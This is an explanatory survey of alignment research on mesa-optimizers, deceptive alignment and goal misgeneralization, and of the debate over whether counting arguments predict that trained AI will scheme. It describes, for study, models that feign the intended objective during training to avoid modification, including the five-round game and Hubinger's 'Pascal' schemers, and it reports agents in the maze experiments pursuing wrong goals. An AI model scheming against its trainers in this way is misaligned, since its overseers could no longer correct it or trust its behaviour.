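Hubinger and colleagues also gave reasons why training might not produce an optimizer. Search takes time, so a penalty on computing time would favor tuned responses. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it might never reach a search procedure that is useless until most of its parts are in place. They called their formula a toy model with many questionable assumptions, and their work as a whole speculative.

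### Deceptive alignment

The most alarming possibility in the paper was a model that behaves well in training for the sake of a different objective. The authors called this deceptive alignment, and many researchers now call it scheming. They proposed three necessary conditions:

- The model's objective extends across parameter updates, so that it has something to lose if training changes it.
- The model can represent the fact that training selects it for a base objective, and has some idea what that objective is.
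- The model expects the threat of modification to end at some point.

They gave the example of a simple game with five rounds. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. The training program can modify the agent only after the first two rounds. If the agent goes to B in the first round, the program changes the agent's objective to A, and the agent reaches B only once. If the agent goes to A in both rounds, the program leaves it alone, and it can reach B in the remaining three. An agent that understood this would pretend to have the base objective for the first two rounds.

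The example shows that deception can be the best strategy for an agent that already has the wrong objective and knows the rules. It does not estimate how likely training is to create such an agent. "Risks from Learned Optimization" treated whether the conditions were possible and whether they were likely as separate questions. It did argue that most objectives that fit the training data would be the wrong ones, an early form of the counting argument for scheming.

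### The keys and the chests

Shortly after the paper appeared, Matthew Barnett proposed a video game in which researchers could create and study a misaligned mesa-optimizer. An agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. It picks up any key it touches, and if it touches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key is used up. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for keys.

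Suppose an agent is trained in a maze with three keys and six chests. Keys are scarce, so it can open at most three chests. An agent that always heads for the next key will keep running into chests on the way, so "collect keys" earns about as much as "open chests". In a maze with six keys and three chests, the agent needs only three keys, but if it learned to collect keys, it will go after all six. The last three are worthless, and if time is short, it may leave chests unopened.

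Within months, Barnett concluded in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019) that this game undermined the paper's definition. The agent in Barnett's example is a small neural network that follows a wall until a key comes into view, then moves toward the key. It never lists possible routes or scores them. The only selection comes at the end, when the program picks the action the network gave the highest number. By the paper's definition this network is not an optimizer, yet it competently gets the wrong thing.

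Barnett also argued that humans, the supposed standard example of mesa-optimizers, do not fit the definition either. People usually consider at most three or four alternatives before they act, and habit and intuition have already largely determined their choice. Barnett doubted that anyone could extract a coherent objective from a human brain, let alone an explicit one.

Some commenters thought this went too far. One pointed to terrorists who plan an attack, and another to someone working out how to get out of debt. The second also imagined three prisoners. Alice thinks only about escape, Carol would leave only if she found an open door, and Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day but spends one hour planning a breakout. A prison architect should worry about Bob almost as much as about Alice. A system may therefore be dangerous even if only a modest part of its behavior comes from explicit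 search.

Under this reply, humans still count as partial examples of mesa-optimizers, but the key collector does not, because it does no planning at all. The key collector is harmless, though. When a commenter asked for a realistic case of dangerous behavior without any mesa-optimizer, Barnett admitted that the post had not argued this point adequately, and argued instead that if humans are dangerous and are not mesa-optimizers, then danger does not require mesa-optimizers.

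The disagreement had practical consequences. Anyone who accepts the 2019 definition might try to make a model safe by finding and reading the objective inside its network, but there is no such objective if the network contains only habits that work well together.

### What one of the authors gave up

Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote the paper, had noticed part of the problem when Barnett first proposed the game. He welcomed it as a demonstration of an inner alignment failure but warned that key collecting might not be evidence of mesa-optimization if the agent's policy was very simple.

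In reply to Barnett's later objection, Mikulik separated two claims that the paper had run together. Mikulik was "happy to drop" the claim that optimization is a good description of agents, but kept the claim that a system's own goals generally differ from the reward that training used to select it. The second claim survives because one can distinguish a system's goal from the criterion that selected the system without knowing exactly what a goal is. Mikulik added that, in hindsight, the paper's analysis could have taken a broader view.

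This concession is unusually clear because it identifies the step at fault and the part that remains. But one author made it in a comment under someone else's post, so a reader of the paper would not come across it. Rohin Shah, who had made the objection to coherence arguments, thought most people came away from the paper worrying about explicit search. He wanted them to worry about any system usefully described as pursuing the wrong goal, however it works internally.

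The paper itself had come close to this. In a footnote, it calls it unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. Its discussion of the red doors describes the danger as a system whose "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". Barnett's objection therefore removed an assumption that the paper had flagged as uncertain, and left intact a claim that the paper had already made.

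### Four attempts at a better name

Barnett proposed replacing talk of mesa-optimizers with "malign generalization", a term credited to Hjalmar Wijk, and other names followed. Malign generalization covers any case where a system trained on one objective does something so bad once in use that its developers would rather it had failed completely.

| Term | What it drops | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
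| Malign generalization (2019) | Search, and any mention of goals | A system trained for one thing does something much worse in use |
| Objective robustness (2020) | Search | A model's behavior points to an objective, which may differ from the training objective |
| Inner alignment in the generalization-focused sense (2021) | Search, and the need to find an objective inside the model | The model acts competently in new situations but not as people want |
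| Goal misgeneralization (2022) | Search | Skills carry over to new situations and the intended goal does not |

Mikulik thought the term "malign generalization" left out too much because it doesn't refer to goals. Researchers need some theory of how goals work in a machine if they want to change those goals.

Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) kept the original meaning of inner alignment and placed it within a wider category, objective robustness. A model is objective robust if the objective its behavior suggests stays aligned with the training objective in new situations. Inner alignment is the special case where the model is a mesa-optimizer. The key collector therefore fails at objective robustness, but inner alignment does not apply to it. Many people had been using "inner alignment" for both, but Hubinger held that only the narrow use was correct.

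In June 2021 the team that had built Barnett's game compared two ways of dividing up the problem. In the objective-focused approach, which follows the 2019 paper, developers first find an objective that would be safe for a model to pursue in every situation, then make sure that the model pursues it. In the generalization-focused approach, which Shah favored, developers first get good behavior on the training examples, then make sure that the model never does anything catastrophic on new ones.

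The second approach has the advantage that developers can check how a model behaves on its training examples, whereas nobody can check an objective against every possible situation. The model that training produces also doesn't depend on how an objective would score situations that never came up in training. By July 2021, *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* had proposed another set of definitions, which dropped objective robustness as a separate category, a change the post called "a bit of a shame".

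### Can behavior alone reveal a goal?

Removing search from the definition revived an older problem. If researchers infer a model's objective from what it does, every model has one, by the same construction that Shah used against coherence arguments and that Hubinger and colleagues had applied to bottle caps. No model is then ever incompetent, since even a robot that falls down the stairs has perfectly achieved the objective of falling down the stairs. To avoid this, researchers have to decide which of a model's actions are mistakes, and for that they already need some idea of its goal.

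Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, offered a statistical answer. Take the path that a system follows in a new environment, and work out how probable that path would be for something pursuing a goal, averaged over many possible goals with a weight for each. Then do the same for devices that simply follow a fixed policy. If the path is more probable under the first description and the reward is low, the system has misgeneralized its goal. In symbols, the test is whether

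p_agent(path) > p_device(path).

Giving a very small weight to the odd goal of doing exactly what the system did stops that goal from making everything an agent. But somebody has to choose the weights, so the definition still depends on a judgement about which goals are plausible.

In an earlier version of their paper, they used the term "objective robustness failure", and they explain in a footnote that they took the new term from a 2022 paper by Shah and colleagues. The change of name did not affect the experiments. In one experiment, they trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles on the way. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

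They also built Barnett's game. They trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. The extra keys earned it nothing, and collecting them delayed the reward for opening chests, which would lower any score that gives later rewards less weight.

In another maze, the agent had learned to reach a yellow line, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. That is a mistake only if the developers cared about shape rather than color, and the agent could not have learned which they cared about from the training reward.

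These results confirm the claim Mikulik kept but provide no evidence for the one he dropped. The team said in 2021 that they had not demonstrated mesa-optimization. Google DeepMind (2022) likewise defined goal misgeneralization without mentioning search. One of its examples had arisen by accident in earlier research, in which an agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order.

### Are inner and outer alignment separate problems?

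Redefining "mesa-optimizer" does not settle whether alignment divides neatly into an inner and an outer part. In 2020 John Wentworth argued that an objective means nothing without the data it applies to. Suppose a program learns to label statements true or false. Swapping the two labels in either the objective or the training data would make it learn the opposite of what people want. The resulting program would be the same in both cases, so it seems arbitrary to blame the objective only in the first. Wentworth concluded that many supposed inner alignment failures are really failures to specify what people want.

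Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, replied that a failure can be both. After a long exchange, Demski observed that everyone involved seemed to agree that training methods might favor dangerous models and that somebody had to solve this. They disagreed about whether to call the problem "inner" or "outer".

By late 2021, Hubinger saw a more substantial limit in the 2019 terms. He still thought they were "really good, for the specific case" they were meant for, but not general enough to cover every way of training a model. He discussed GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict text. In the original sense, an inner-aligned GPT-3 would have the goal of predicting text accurately. Hardly anyone wants that, and people who are optimistic about language models hope they will learn something better from training, such as how to be helpful. Hubinger therefore recommended that developers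 describe the kind of model they hope to get and then ask how likely training is to produce it. Mesa-optimization would be one way training could fail to do so.

Alex Turner attacked the division more directly in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022). The paper describes a common three-step strategy: write a loss function that very closely captures what people want, train the AI on it, and get the AI to care only about that objective. Turner thought that each step contained an unnecessary difficulty or assumption. For example, he argued that writing an objective that stays safe however hard a clever machine optimizes it is extremely difficult, and also unnecessary, because the purpose of a loss function is to shape the model.

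Teaching is a rough analogy. A teacher who marks spelling and punctuation may be trying to produce students who write with care. The marks do not have to capture everything that makes writing good, and the teacher would be disappointed by a student who cared only about marks. Teaching would be much harder if the teacher insisted on a perfect marking scheme and on students devoted to it.

Turner's argument shows that it may be possible to build a safe system without solving inner and outer alignment separately, but not that this would be easier. A developer who gives up on a perfect objective still has to predict what an imperfect one will produce. One critic agreed with Turner that matching the model's goal to the training objective is neither necessary nor sufficient for good behavior, but still found it useful to divide the work into specifying a reward and getting the model to learn an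 adequate policy. Turner also relied on the separate claim that trained models do not optimize for reward.

Hubinger's comments on GPT-3 and Turner's objection both reject the assumption that a developer should want a model to pursue its training objective. The 2019 paper had said that if developers could not reliably prevent mesa-optimizers, they would need to solve both outer and inner alignment to make those optimizers pursue the intended goal. Hubinger, its first author, had moved away from that framing for language models a year before Turner's post.

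### Attempts at a formal version

In 2021 Demski announced a plan to state the inner alignment problem mathematically. He thought people had mistaken the paper's illustrations for its main point. For example, some believed that a system trained only to predict text was safe because nothing in its training resembled the pressures that shaped animals. Demski thought the problem was that nobody had a good argument to rule out misaligned optimizers in any of these cases.

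This restatement is much easier to defend because it does not predict that training will produce a mesa-optimizer. It is also weaker, since the absence of a proof is worrying only if we have an independent reason to expect danger. Demski called the stories about evolution and search merely illustrative, but his version needs them, or something like them, to provide that reason.

He then considered whether a preference for simple models could prevent mesa-optimizers. Preferring short programs does not help, because a search procedure can be very short. Preferring programs that need few computing steps rules out only extremely long searches.

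A third option combines the two by adding one bit to a program's effective length each time its running time doubles. Suppose the program needs n bits of information. It can store them, which adds n bits to its length, or find them through a search of 2ⁿ steps, which takes n doublings and so also adds n bits. Any faster search adds fewer bits than storage, so the penalty still allows many programs that search. These arguments show why some obvious safeguards fail, but not that gradient descent would find such a program, and Demski conceded that he had only gestured at "a cloud of possible formal versions" of the problem.

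Another critic claimed that robust alignment, the paper's name for a mesa-objective that agrees with the base objective in all situations, is impossible because the two objectives score different kinds of thing. The base objective scores whole models, since training chooses between models, while the mesa-objective scores the plans or actions that one model is considering. On this view, the two cannot agree or disagree, just as a school's rule for ranking job applicants cannot agree or disagree with a teacher's rule for ranking essays.

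One reply in effect parodied the critic's argument by imagining two robots, one that wants to fill the world with paperclips and one that wants to fill it with staples. Each robot ranks only its own possible actions, so by the critic's reasoning their goals could not conflict. But they obviously do, because both robots are trying to change the same world. Another commenter sketched a fix. Training judges a model by its outputs, so researchers can often translate both objectives into scores for outputs and compare those. The school could do the same if it hired teachers according to how they marked a set of sample essays.

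The critic had already acknowledged that the chosen formalization might be at fault, and that researchers might be able to define the comparison case by case. The comparison is easy to define for the maze with red doors, since both objectives concern what the agent reaches. It is harder to define for a model that predicts text, where the training objective scores probabilities for the next word and a goal such as helpfulness concerns people. So the objection shows that the paper used the word "agree" without a general definition, but it does not prove that robust alignment is impossible.

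### Correction or renaming?

The older vocabulary remained in use after the new one appeared. In 2022, the same year DeepMind published its definition of goal misgeneralization, Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* explained the 2019 terms to a wide audience, using the original paper as its main source. Bales and colleagues use the newer term.

The change from "objective robustness failure" to "goal misgeneralization" was a renaming, as a footnote by Langosco and colleagues confirms. Dropping internal search was a correction, made after Barnett identified a fault and Mikulik gave up the claim that depended on it. Later definitions left out internal search. The correction was narrow, because Hubinger and colleagues had never said that every failure of this kind involves search.

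The broader term can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. An agent that runs past a coin shows that training can produce the wrong goal. Deceptive alignment requires much more, including an objective that extends across updates and some grasp of how training works, and the key collector has neither. Langosco and colleagues warn in their introduction that systems which competently pursue the wrong goal may seek power and deceive their operators, but their video game experiments do not test this warning or the 2019 theory's claims about deception.

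## Does counting possible goals show that trained AI will scheme?

If a model has the wrong long-term goal, and knows that its developers will change it when it misbehaves, it has a good reason to behave well in training. How likely training is to produce such a model is a separate question. The best-known answer is the counting argument, which is that many more possible goals would lead a model to scheme than to behave well sincerely, so training will probably produce a schemer.

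Hubinger, first author of the 2019 paper that introduced deceptive alignment, made the argument at length in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk he published in August 2022. *Scheming AIs* (2023), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, distinguished a strict version of the argument from a looser one that he found more persuasive.

### Christs, Luthers and Pascals

Hubinger began by pointing out that a model that has the goals its developers intended and a model that only pretends to have them will behave the same way in training, so nobody can tell them apart by watching. The developers could get either one, depending on inductive bias, as with the agent that learned to collect shields.

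He then assumed that training is so varied and demanding that a model can succeed only if it fully understands what its developers want. Three kinds of model could get a perfect score. Borrowing an analogy from the researcher Buck Shlegeris, Hubinger compared them to people who follow the Bible perfectly:

- Jesus Christ follows it because he is God and wants the same things as God. The corresponding model has the developers' exact goal built in.
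- Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible tells him, so he studies it closely. The corresponding model has a goal that points to its own understanding of what the developers want.
- Blaise Pascal cares about something else but expects punishment if he disobeys. The corresponding model is a schemer.

Hubinger said there is only one possible Christ, because there is only one way to want exactly what God wants. There are several possible Luthers, because a Luther can point to any of many equivalent copies of the Bible. There are a huge number of possible Pascals, because a Pascal, who stands for the deceptive model, can care about anything as long as he cares about it over the long term. Picking out a Pascal should therefore take less information, so training that favors simple models is more likely to produce one.

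Hubinger also gave a more concrete version, in which a model consists of a picture of the world, a procedure for making plans, and an objective. All three kinds of model need much the same picture and procedure, so they differ mainly in their objectives. Christ's objective has to spell out everything the developers want, and Luther's has to point to it correctly. Pascal's can be the simplest thing to care about over the long term, such as gold coins or paperclips. If developers ask for more complicated behavior, Christ's and Luther's objectives have to become more complex, while Pascal's can stay the same.

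Schemers, the Pascals in Hubinger's analogy, need extra computation to work out that pleasing their trainers will serve their own goals. A training method that strongly favored fast models would therefore discourage scheming, but Hubinger expected developers to avoid such a method because its models would generalize badly.

This reasoning applies only if training reaches roughly the same simple solution whatever route it takes. Hubinger leaned slightly toward this view. For the case where the route does matter, he argued without counting goals that once a model understands its training, turning one of its crude goals into a long-term goal is a small change that immediately improves its score. He concluded that deception was the default outcome either way, but he called the talk a simplified story and did not know how strongly training would favor schemers. If that advantage were 10 bits,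 a modest change to training might overcome it, but if it were 10,000 bits, developers might have to redesign training.

### The strict and hazy versions

Carlsmith's strict counting argument has four steps:

1. A model that does not scheme needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward.
2. A schemer can get high reward with a very wide range of goals, provided they extend beyond the current training episode.
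3. In this sense, more possible schemers than non-schemers get high reward.
4. Other things equal, we should therefore expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith did not endorse the last step, because training might favor one kind of model over the other. He gave more weight to what he called the hazy counting argument. In this argument, there seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid them all. He admitted that this was "not especially principled", but it still influenced his view. He also thought that some version of the counting argument lay behind most of the other arguments for expecting schemers.

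The strict argument is meant to show that scheming is the expected result, and the hazy one only that scheming is too likely to ignore. An objection could therefore refute the strict argument and still leave good reason to worry about scheming.

### A parody about memorizing sums

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope set out to refute both versions in an essay for the blog AI Optimists, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (February 2024). They began with a parody argument about overfitting, in which a network gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. A network that generalizes must compute something fairly specific, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new examples. In this sense more networks overfit than generalize, so by the parody's reasoning, other things equal, we should expect training to produce one that overfits.

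To see how badly this fails, they considered a network that researchers had trained to add two numbers of up to four digits. Each number can take 10,000 values, so there are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible problems. The answers run from 0 to 19,998, which makes 19,999 possible sums. A function that assigns some answer to every problem, right or wrong, is therefore one of

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 1.10 × 10^430,100,828

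possibilities. The network trained on 992 problems. If we fix the correct answers to those and let the other answers be anything, the number of functions that remain is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561.

Only one of these functions gets every sum right. A function picked at random from the rest would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting each new problem right, so it would answer about 5,000 out of nearly 100 million correctly. Belrose and Pope found that the proportion of functions with even 50% accuracy on new problems was too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Yet the real network learned to add numbers it had not seen.

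The parody also conflicts with the fact that wider networks usually generalize better. It implies that larger networks should generalize worse, because they can represent more bad functions. Networks can learn these bad functions, as Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed by deliberately training networks to do well on the training examples and badly on others. In one comparison, these networks got nearly every training example right but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, even though bad networks lay close by in the space of parameter settings.

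This parody is effective because it keeps the inference from "more" to "probable" and reaches a conclusion that anyone can check and find false. It shows that the number of functions with some property is a very poor guide to what training will produce. If the strict argument counts functions in this way, it fails.

Belrose and Pope thought that the hazy version failed too. They argued that networks seem to have many ways to overfit, so by the same reasoning we should take overfitting very seriously unless someone can explain why training avoids it. The parody is less decisive here, because many researchers did take overfitting seriously before the evidence came in, and it isn't obvious that they were wrong to.

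### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope blamed the failure of both arguments on the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when nothing favors one over another. The principle works for dice, they argued, because people make dice to land on each face equally often. If we apply it instead to the angle at which a die comes to rest, we should expect dice to often stop balanced on a corner. And if we divide the possibilities into "it happens" and "it doesn't", the principle gives any event a 50% chance.

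One of their footnotes cites Bertrand's paradox, a classic example of the same problem. A triangle with three equal sides sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circumference. A random chord, which is a straight line joining two points on the circle, is then drawn. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- Choose the two endpoints at random. Put the first at a corner of the triangle. The chord is longer than a side if the second falls on the third of the circumference between the other two corners, so the probability is 1/3.
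- Choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer than a side if the point is in the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.
- Choose a random point inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies inside a circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

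Someone who knows nothing about training could treat all goals as equally likely, or all patterns of behavior, or all settings of a network's parameters. Schemers might make up most of one of these sets and be rare in another.

Spreading probability evenly is not always a mistake. In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a reader named Larks pointed out that counting works well in daily life. For example, any particular person is unlikely to be the first one you meet at school. In Carlsmith's example, one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer. It seems sensible to start by suspecting each resident about equally, even though nobody designed the town to choose murderers fairly. Belrose and Pope gave no general account of when such reasoning is safe, so their objection to spreading probability evenly is weaker than the parody.

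### Do models have a separate place for goals?

One restriction on the principle of indifference might save the counting argument while still rejecting the parody. The philosopher Michael Huemer proposes that we apply indifference only to the most basic variable in an explanation. If a model's goal explains its behavior, we could then count possible goals, including those of schemers, but not possible behaviors, such as ways to answer addition problems.

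To block this, Belrose and Pope rejected "goal realism", their name for the view that a model has a goal underlying its behavior, which someone could replace while leaving the rest of the model alone. They preferred "goal reductionism", on which a model learns many habits suited to particular situations, and people sometimes find it convenient to summarize these as a goal. They also argued that a replaceable goal would be inefficient, because the model would have to keep information that is useless for its present goal in case it ever got another.

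They imagined a hospital planner that asks a language model for many possible plans for an operation, scores each one by its risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. The planner searches for a low score on an explicit objective, so it fits the 2019 definition of an optimizer. If it considered vastly more plans, it would probably find some that fool the scoring system, such as telling the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, but it would not start blackmailing the hospital's managers to prevent lawsuits.

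Belrose and Pope made a similar point about frogs. A frog snaps at flies, but in its natural surroundings it would catch just as many by snapping at small black dots. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought this was a problem for the theory of natural selection, because nothing in the frog's history could select for the goal of catching flies in particular. Belrose and Pope replied that there is no precise inner goal to select for, and that evolution and training only have to produce the right behavior in the situations that are likely to come up.

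David Mathers, another commenter, thought the frog example treated two questions as one. Something in the frog's brain may really represent a target and cause the frog to snap, even if no fact determines whether the target is flies or black dots. Carlsmith gave a more familiar example, in which his goal of going to New York is part of a perfectly good explanation of why he buys a plane ticket there. When Matthew Barnett raised a similar worry, Belrose replied that the essay was not intended to deny that some AI systems will be "well-described as having goals". Its section on goals was a fallback for readers who still accepted some form of indifference.

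The objection therefore doesn't show that models can't scheme, but it weakens Hubinger's concrete version of the argument, which compares models by the length of an objective separate from everything else. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who rejected the overfitting parody, was much more sympathetic to this part of the essay. He thought there are good arguments for a serious probability of scheming if models have a fixed slot for goals, but that the first models useful enough to transform society might not have such a slot.

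### Functions, programs and parameter settings

Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope had counted functions when they should have counted programs. A function is a complete table of inputs and outputs. Many programs can compute the same function, and training has to find a program, or something like one. He posed a simpler version of the parody as a puzzle. It argues that a model trained on points along a straight line should memorize them, because there is only one way to continue the line but endless ways to memorize the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere. Hubinger said the mistake was to count only one way to continue the line. Many programs do it, and anyone can make more by adding comments or other material that the computer ignores.

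Suppose we generate a very long string of bits by tossing a fair coin, then run it as a program. If k bits are enough to specify a function and the computer ignores the rest, every string that starts with those k bits produces that function, which happens with probability 2^−k. So 1 in 1,024 long strings produces a function that needs 10 bits, and 1 in 2^100 produces one that needs 100 bits. The simpler function is therefore 2^90, or about 10^27, times as common.

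The same effect appears among programs of fixed length. *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* gives the example of a program 1,000 bits long. Adding 1,000 bits of dead code, which never runs, yields nearly 2^1,000 different programs of 2,000 bits that all make the same prediction. In the Solomonoff prior, an idealized rule for assigning probabilities to predictions, the probability of an output x is the sum over all programs p that produce it:

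P(x) = Σ 2^−|p|,

where |p| is the length of the program in bits.

This reverses the result for the addition network. Storing one of 19,999 possible answers takes about 14.3 bits, so a program that memorizes 992 answers needs at least 14,200 bits. Such programs can give any answers to the other problems, but together they get a share of only about 2^−14,200. If a program that adds the numbers takes 1,000 bits, its share is 2^−1,000, which is larger by a factor of 2^13,200. Counting this way, we should expect the network to generalize, as it did.

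Hubinger concluded that the parody's failure has no bearing on counting arguments done properly. Belrose replied that training adjusts the parameters of a network whose size and running time are fixed, rather than searching through programs of different lengths. Hubinger agreed that the Solomonoff prior is a poor model of real networks. He said he had used it because it is easy to reason about, and that one could restrict the calculation to programs of a fixed size without changing the lesson.

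They also disagreed about whether the calculation relies on indifference. Belrose held that a preference for short programs is a substantial assumption about what is likely. Hubinger answered that it follows from giving each bit an equal chance of being 0 or 1. That is correct, but equal chances for bits are still an assumption, and Bertrand's paradox shows how much can depend on which things get equal chances. The assumption is better than equal chances for functions because it gets generalization right. Counting the parameter settings of actual networks would be better still, and Hubinger had described some evidence for this approach in his talk. Chris Mingard and colleagues found that gradient descent arrives at a given function about as often as random draws from the network's starting distribution do, considering only draws that perform well.

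### Had Hubinger always meant this?

Alex Turner, who had criticized the division between inner and outer alignment in 2022, asked Hubinger whether he really disagreed with the essay. Turner pointed out that an earlier draft had said both counting arguments failed because they confused functions with parameter settings. Hubinger said he would be much happier with that diagnosis and agreed that counting functions "won't work". But he added that the counting arguments he liked had always been about parameter settings.

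Turner found this hard to reconcile with the talk, because if Hubinger had been counting parameter settings, there should have been many Christs rather than one. A network has many internal symmetries. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the parameters but leaves the network's behavior exactly the same. Hubinger answered that he had been explaining the argument to an audience at a very high level.

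The talk partly supports each of them. It defines simplicity as the number of bits needed to find a model in the space of all models, which is not how anyone would describe a count of functions. Greenblatt read it this way too. He thought the comparison with overfitting was a straw man, since earlier writers had talked about "bits" and "complexity" and were not assuming that all functions were equally likely. But he also called the talk's arguments sloppy and said that the claim about a single Christ was simply wrong for real networks. A defender of the essay replied by quoting the passage about Christs, Luthers and Pascals and asking why having more Pascals would matter unless each had a roughly similar probability.

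The idea of counting in bits was on record in 2022, so Hubinger did not invent the restatement to escape the parody. But his conclusion would have to rest on a count of parameter settings, which was not on record then.

Turner pressed this point in a memo published on March 5, 2024. He wrote that a repaired argument would have to estimate how much of the space of parameter settings leads to scheming, which means working out how many ways a network can implement each kind of behavior, allowing for its symmetries. Nobody can do this for future networks, and anyone who could would probably be able to make fundamental contributions to the theory of why neural networks generalize. Hubinger had agreed in the comments that researchers do not understand parameter space well enough to do this count effectively. Turner saw no reason to assume that a valid version of the argument existed, and said he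 would consider the case closed until someone produced one.

Belrose had made the same demand more specifically. Mathematicians can approximate certain very wide networks by a random process whose properties they understand, and Belrose suggested this as a more realistic starting point. Hubinger said this was exactly the sort of counting argument he liked, but that it is hard to connect such low-level mathematics to something like deception. Belrose told him to make the argument, because no one had published it. Hubinger conceded that there was little good formal analysis in print, and said he had become more hopeful about settling the question by experiment.

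Turner's conclusion was narrower than the essay's title. He said that counting possible goals gives almost no evidence that a model trained to predict text and then adjusted with human feedback will scheme. He explicitly excluded systems trained to pursue goals on their own, which are now common.

### Where did Bob have dinner?

Carlsmith welcomed *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* in a long comment and said it would be very good news if the arguments for scheming were all bogus. But he wasn't persuaded that its parody of the counting argument should reassure him about the hazy version of that argument.

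Carlsmith imagined that Bob went out to dinner in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican restaurants and one Indian restaurant. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, we should put a substantial probability on Chinese food. Then we learn that Bob also went out for fun last week in a city with 1,000 movie theaters, 100 golf courses and one escape room. Counting would have suggested a movie, but he played golf. Carlsmith thought this should hardly change our minds about whether Bob ate Chinese food. In the same way, learning that training does not produce overfitting need not make us confident that it does not produce schemers.

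It would be different if we knew something about Bob's taste in food. If he had gone out of his way to find Mexican restaurants in another city with far more Chinese ones, that would be strong evidence against his choosing Chinese food. Carlsmith asked what the equivalent evidence would be for training. If training avoids overfitting because it favors models with some property X, do schemers lack X? If X is behaving similarly on old and new examples, schemers arguably have it too, because they pursue the same hidden goal throughout. If X is simplicity, schemers may have an advantage, as Hubinger claimed.

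Overfitting is easier to detect than scheming. An overfitting network gives wrong answers to new problems, so developers soon notice. A schemer would give right answers until it saw a chance to act on its own goal. Good results on new problems therefore show that networks don't overfit, but developers can't use them to tell a schemer from an honest model.

Still, Bob's golf game is a single surprise, whereas neural networks have succeeded in a very large number of cases where counting functions would lead someone to expect failure. Someone whose counts kept failing should trust the next one less. Carlsmith accepted much of this. He said that counting is for people who have no better evidence, and that he would be happy to give counting arguments less weight if researchers learn enough about what training favors.

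### Are counting and simplicity one argument?

In a later review of the essay, a reader asked what a correct counting argument would look like. If some goals are much more probable than others, it is unclear what counting them shows. For example, if a biased coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, we can be confident that the chance of heads is close to 0.6, even though almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong.

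Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, answered that counting and simplicity are "two sides of the same coin". Counting compares a long list of goals, such as "the goal is aardvarks" and "the goal is abacuses", with the single entry "the goal is helpfulness". The simplicity argument starts from a program that says only "the goal is", which is shorter than one that says "the goal is helpfulness". The shorter program would take its goal from whatever bits came next. Each way of filling in those bits gives one of the goals on the long list, so the list and the short program describe the same thing. Byrnes's comment led the reviewer to lower his vote for the essay.

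This is true for programs made of random bits, and it explains why Hubinger could move so easily from the number of Pascals to the simplest Pascal. Suppose that specifying an acceptable goal takes g bits, and that a schemer can have any goal but needs s extra bits for the machinery of scheming. There are then 2^(g − s) schemers for every honest model. If g is 30 and s is 10, the ratio is about a million to one, and swapping the two values reverses it. The argument therefore needs g to be larger than s, but nobody knows either number for a real network.

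Carlsmith had tried to estimate the first of them in 2023. He treated simplicity as a separate argument from counting, and warned against calling a hypothesis simple merely because it is probable. He argued that a schemer has to understand honesty and helpfulness as well as any other model does, because it has to fake them. An honest model therefore needs only the extra parameters to point to a concept it already has. If a model has 2^50 concepts, it can label each with 50 bits, so at one parameter per bit, a schemer with the simplest possible goal would need about 50 fewer parameters than an honest model. That is one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion parameters, and Carlsmith thought the extra reasoning needed for scheming probably mattered more.

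Under Hubinger's way of counting, however, each extra bit halves a model's share, so 50 bits would reduce it by a factor of about 10^15. Carlsmith's estimate is small because he had in mind a network that performs better when it saves space, and 50 spare parameters make almost no difference to a large network. Both calculations are reasonable, but they model different effects of training.

Byrnes granted that scheming takes extra computation and that this counts against it, perhaps only slightly. He set the issue aside by assuming very powerful AI, which would already be able to plan and deceive, so training would have developed most of the machinery for scheming anyway. He also accepted that if there are other reasons to think a model can't scheme, counting provides negligible evidence of danger. This fits the game-playing agents that ran past a coin, which had no information about their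 own training. The counting argument therefore depends on separate evidence that a model has the abilities scheming requires.

Greenblatt suggested another repair. A model needs only one internal quantity that tracks its reward almost perfectly, but it may need many predictions about the distant future to do its work. If training attaches the model's motivation to one of these quantities more or less at random, it will more often pick a long-term one. This is a better counting argument than the original because it counts things that a network might contain. But it still assumes that the model has a slot for goals and that each quantity has a similar chance of filling it.

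### The dispute in May 2026

A post of May 22, 2026 used Bertrand's paradox to criticize counting arguments again. Its author compared a list of possible goals to a flat map of the world. Flattening the globe distorts areas, so Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on a common kind of map. Describing a complicated mind by its goal alone may distort probabilities in the same way. The author thought we should ask how training selects models before we argue about which kind makes up the largest share of the possibilities.

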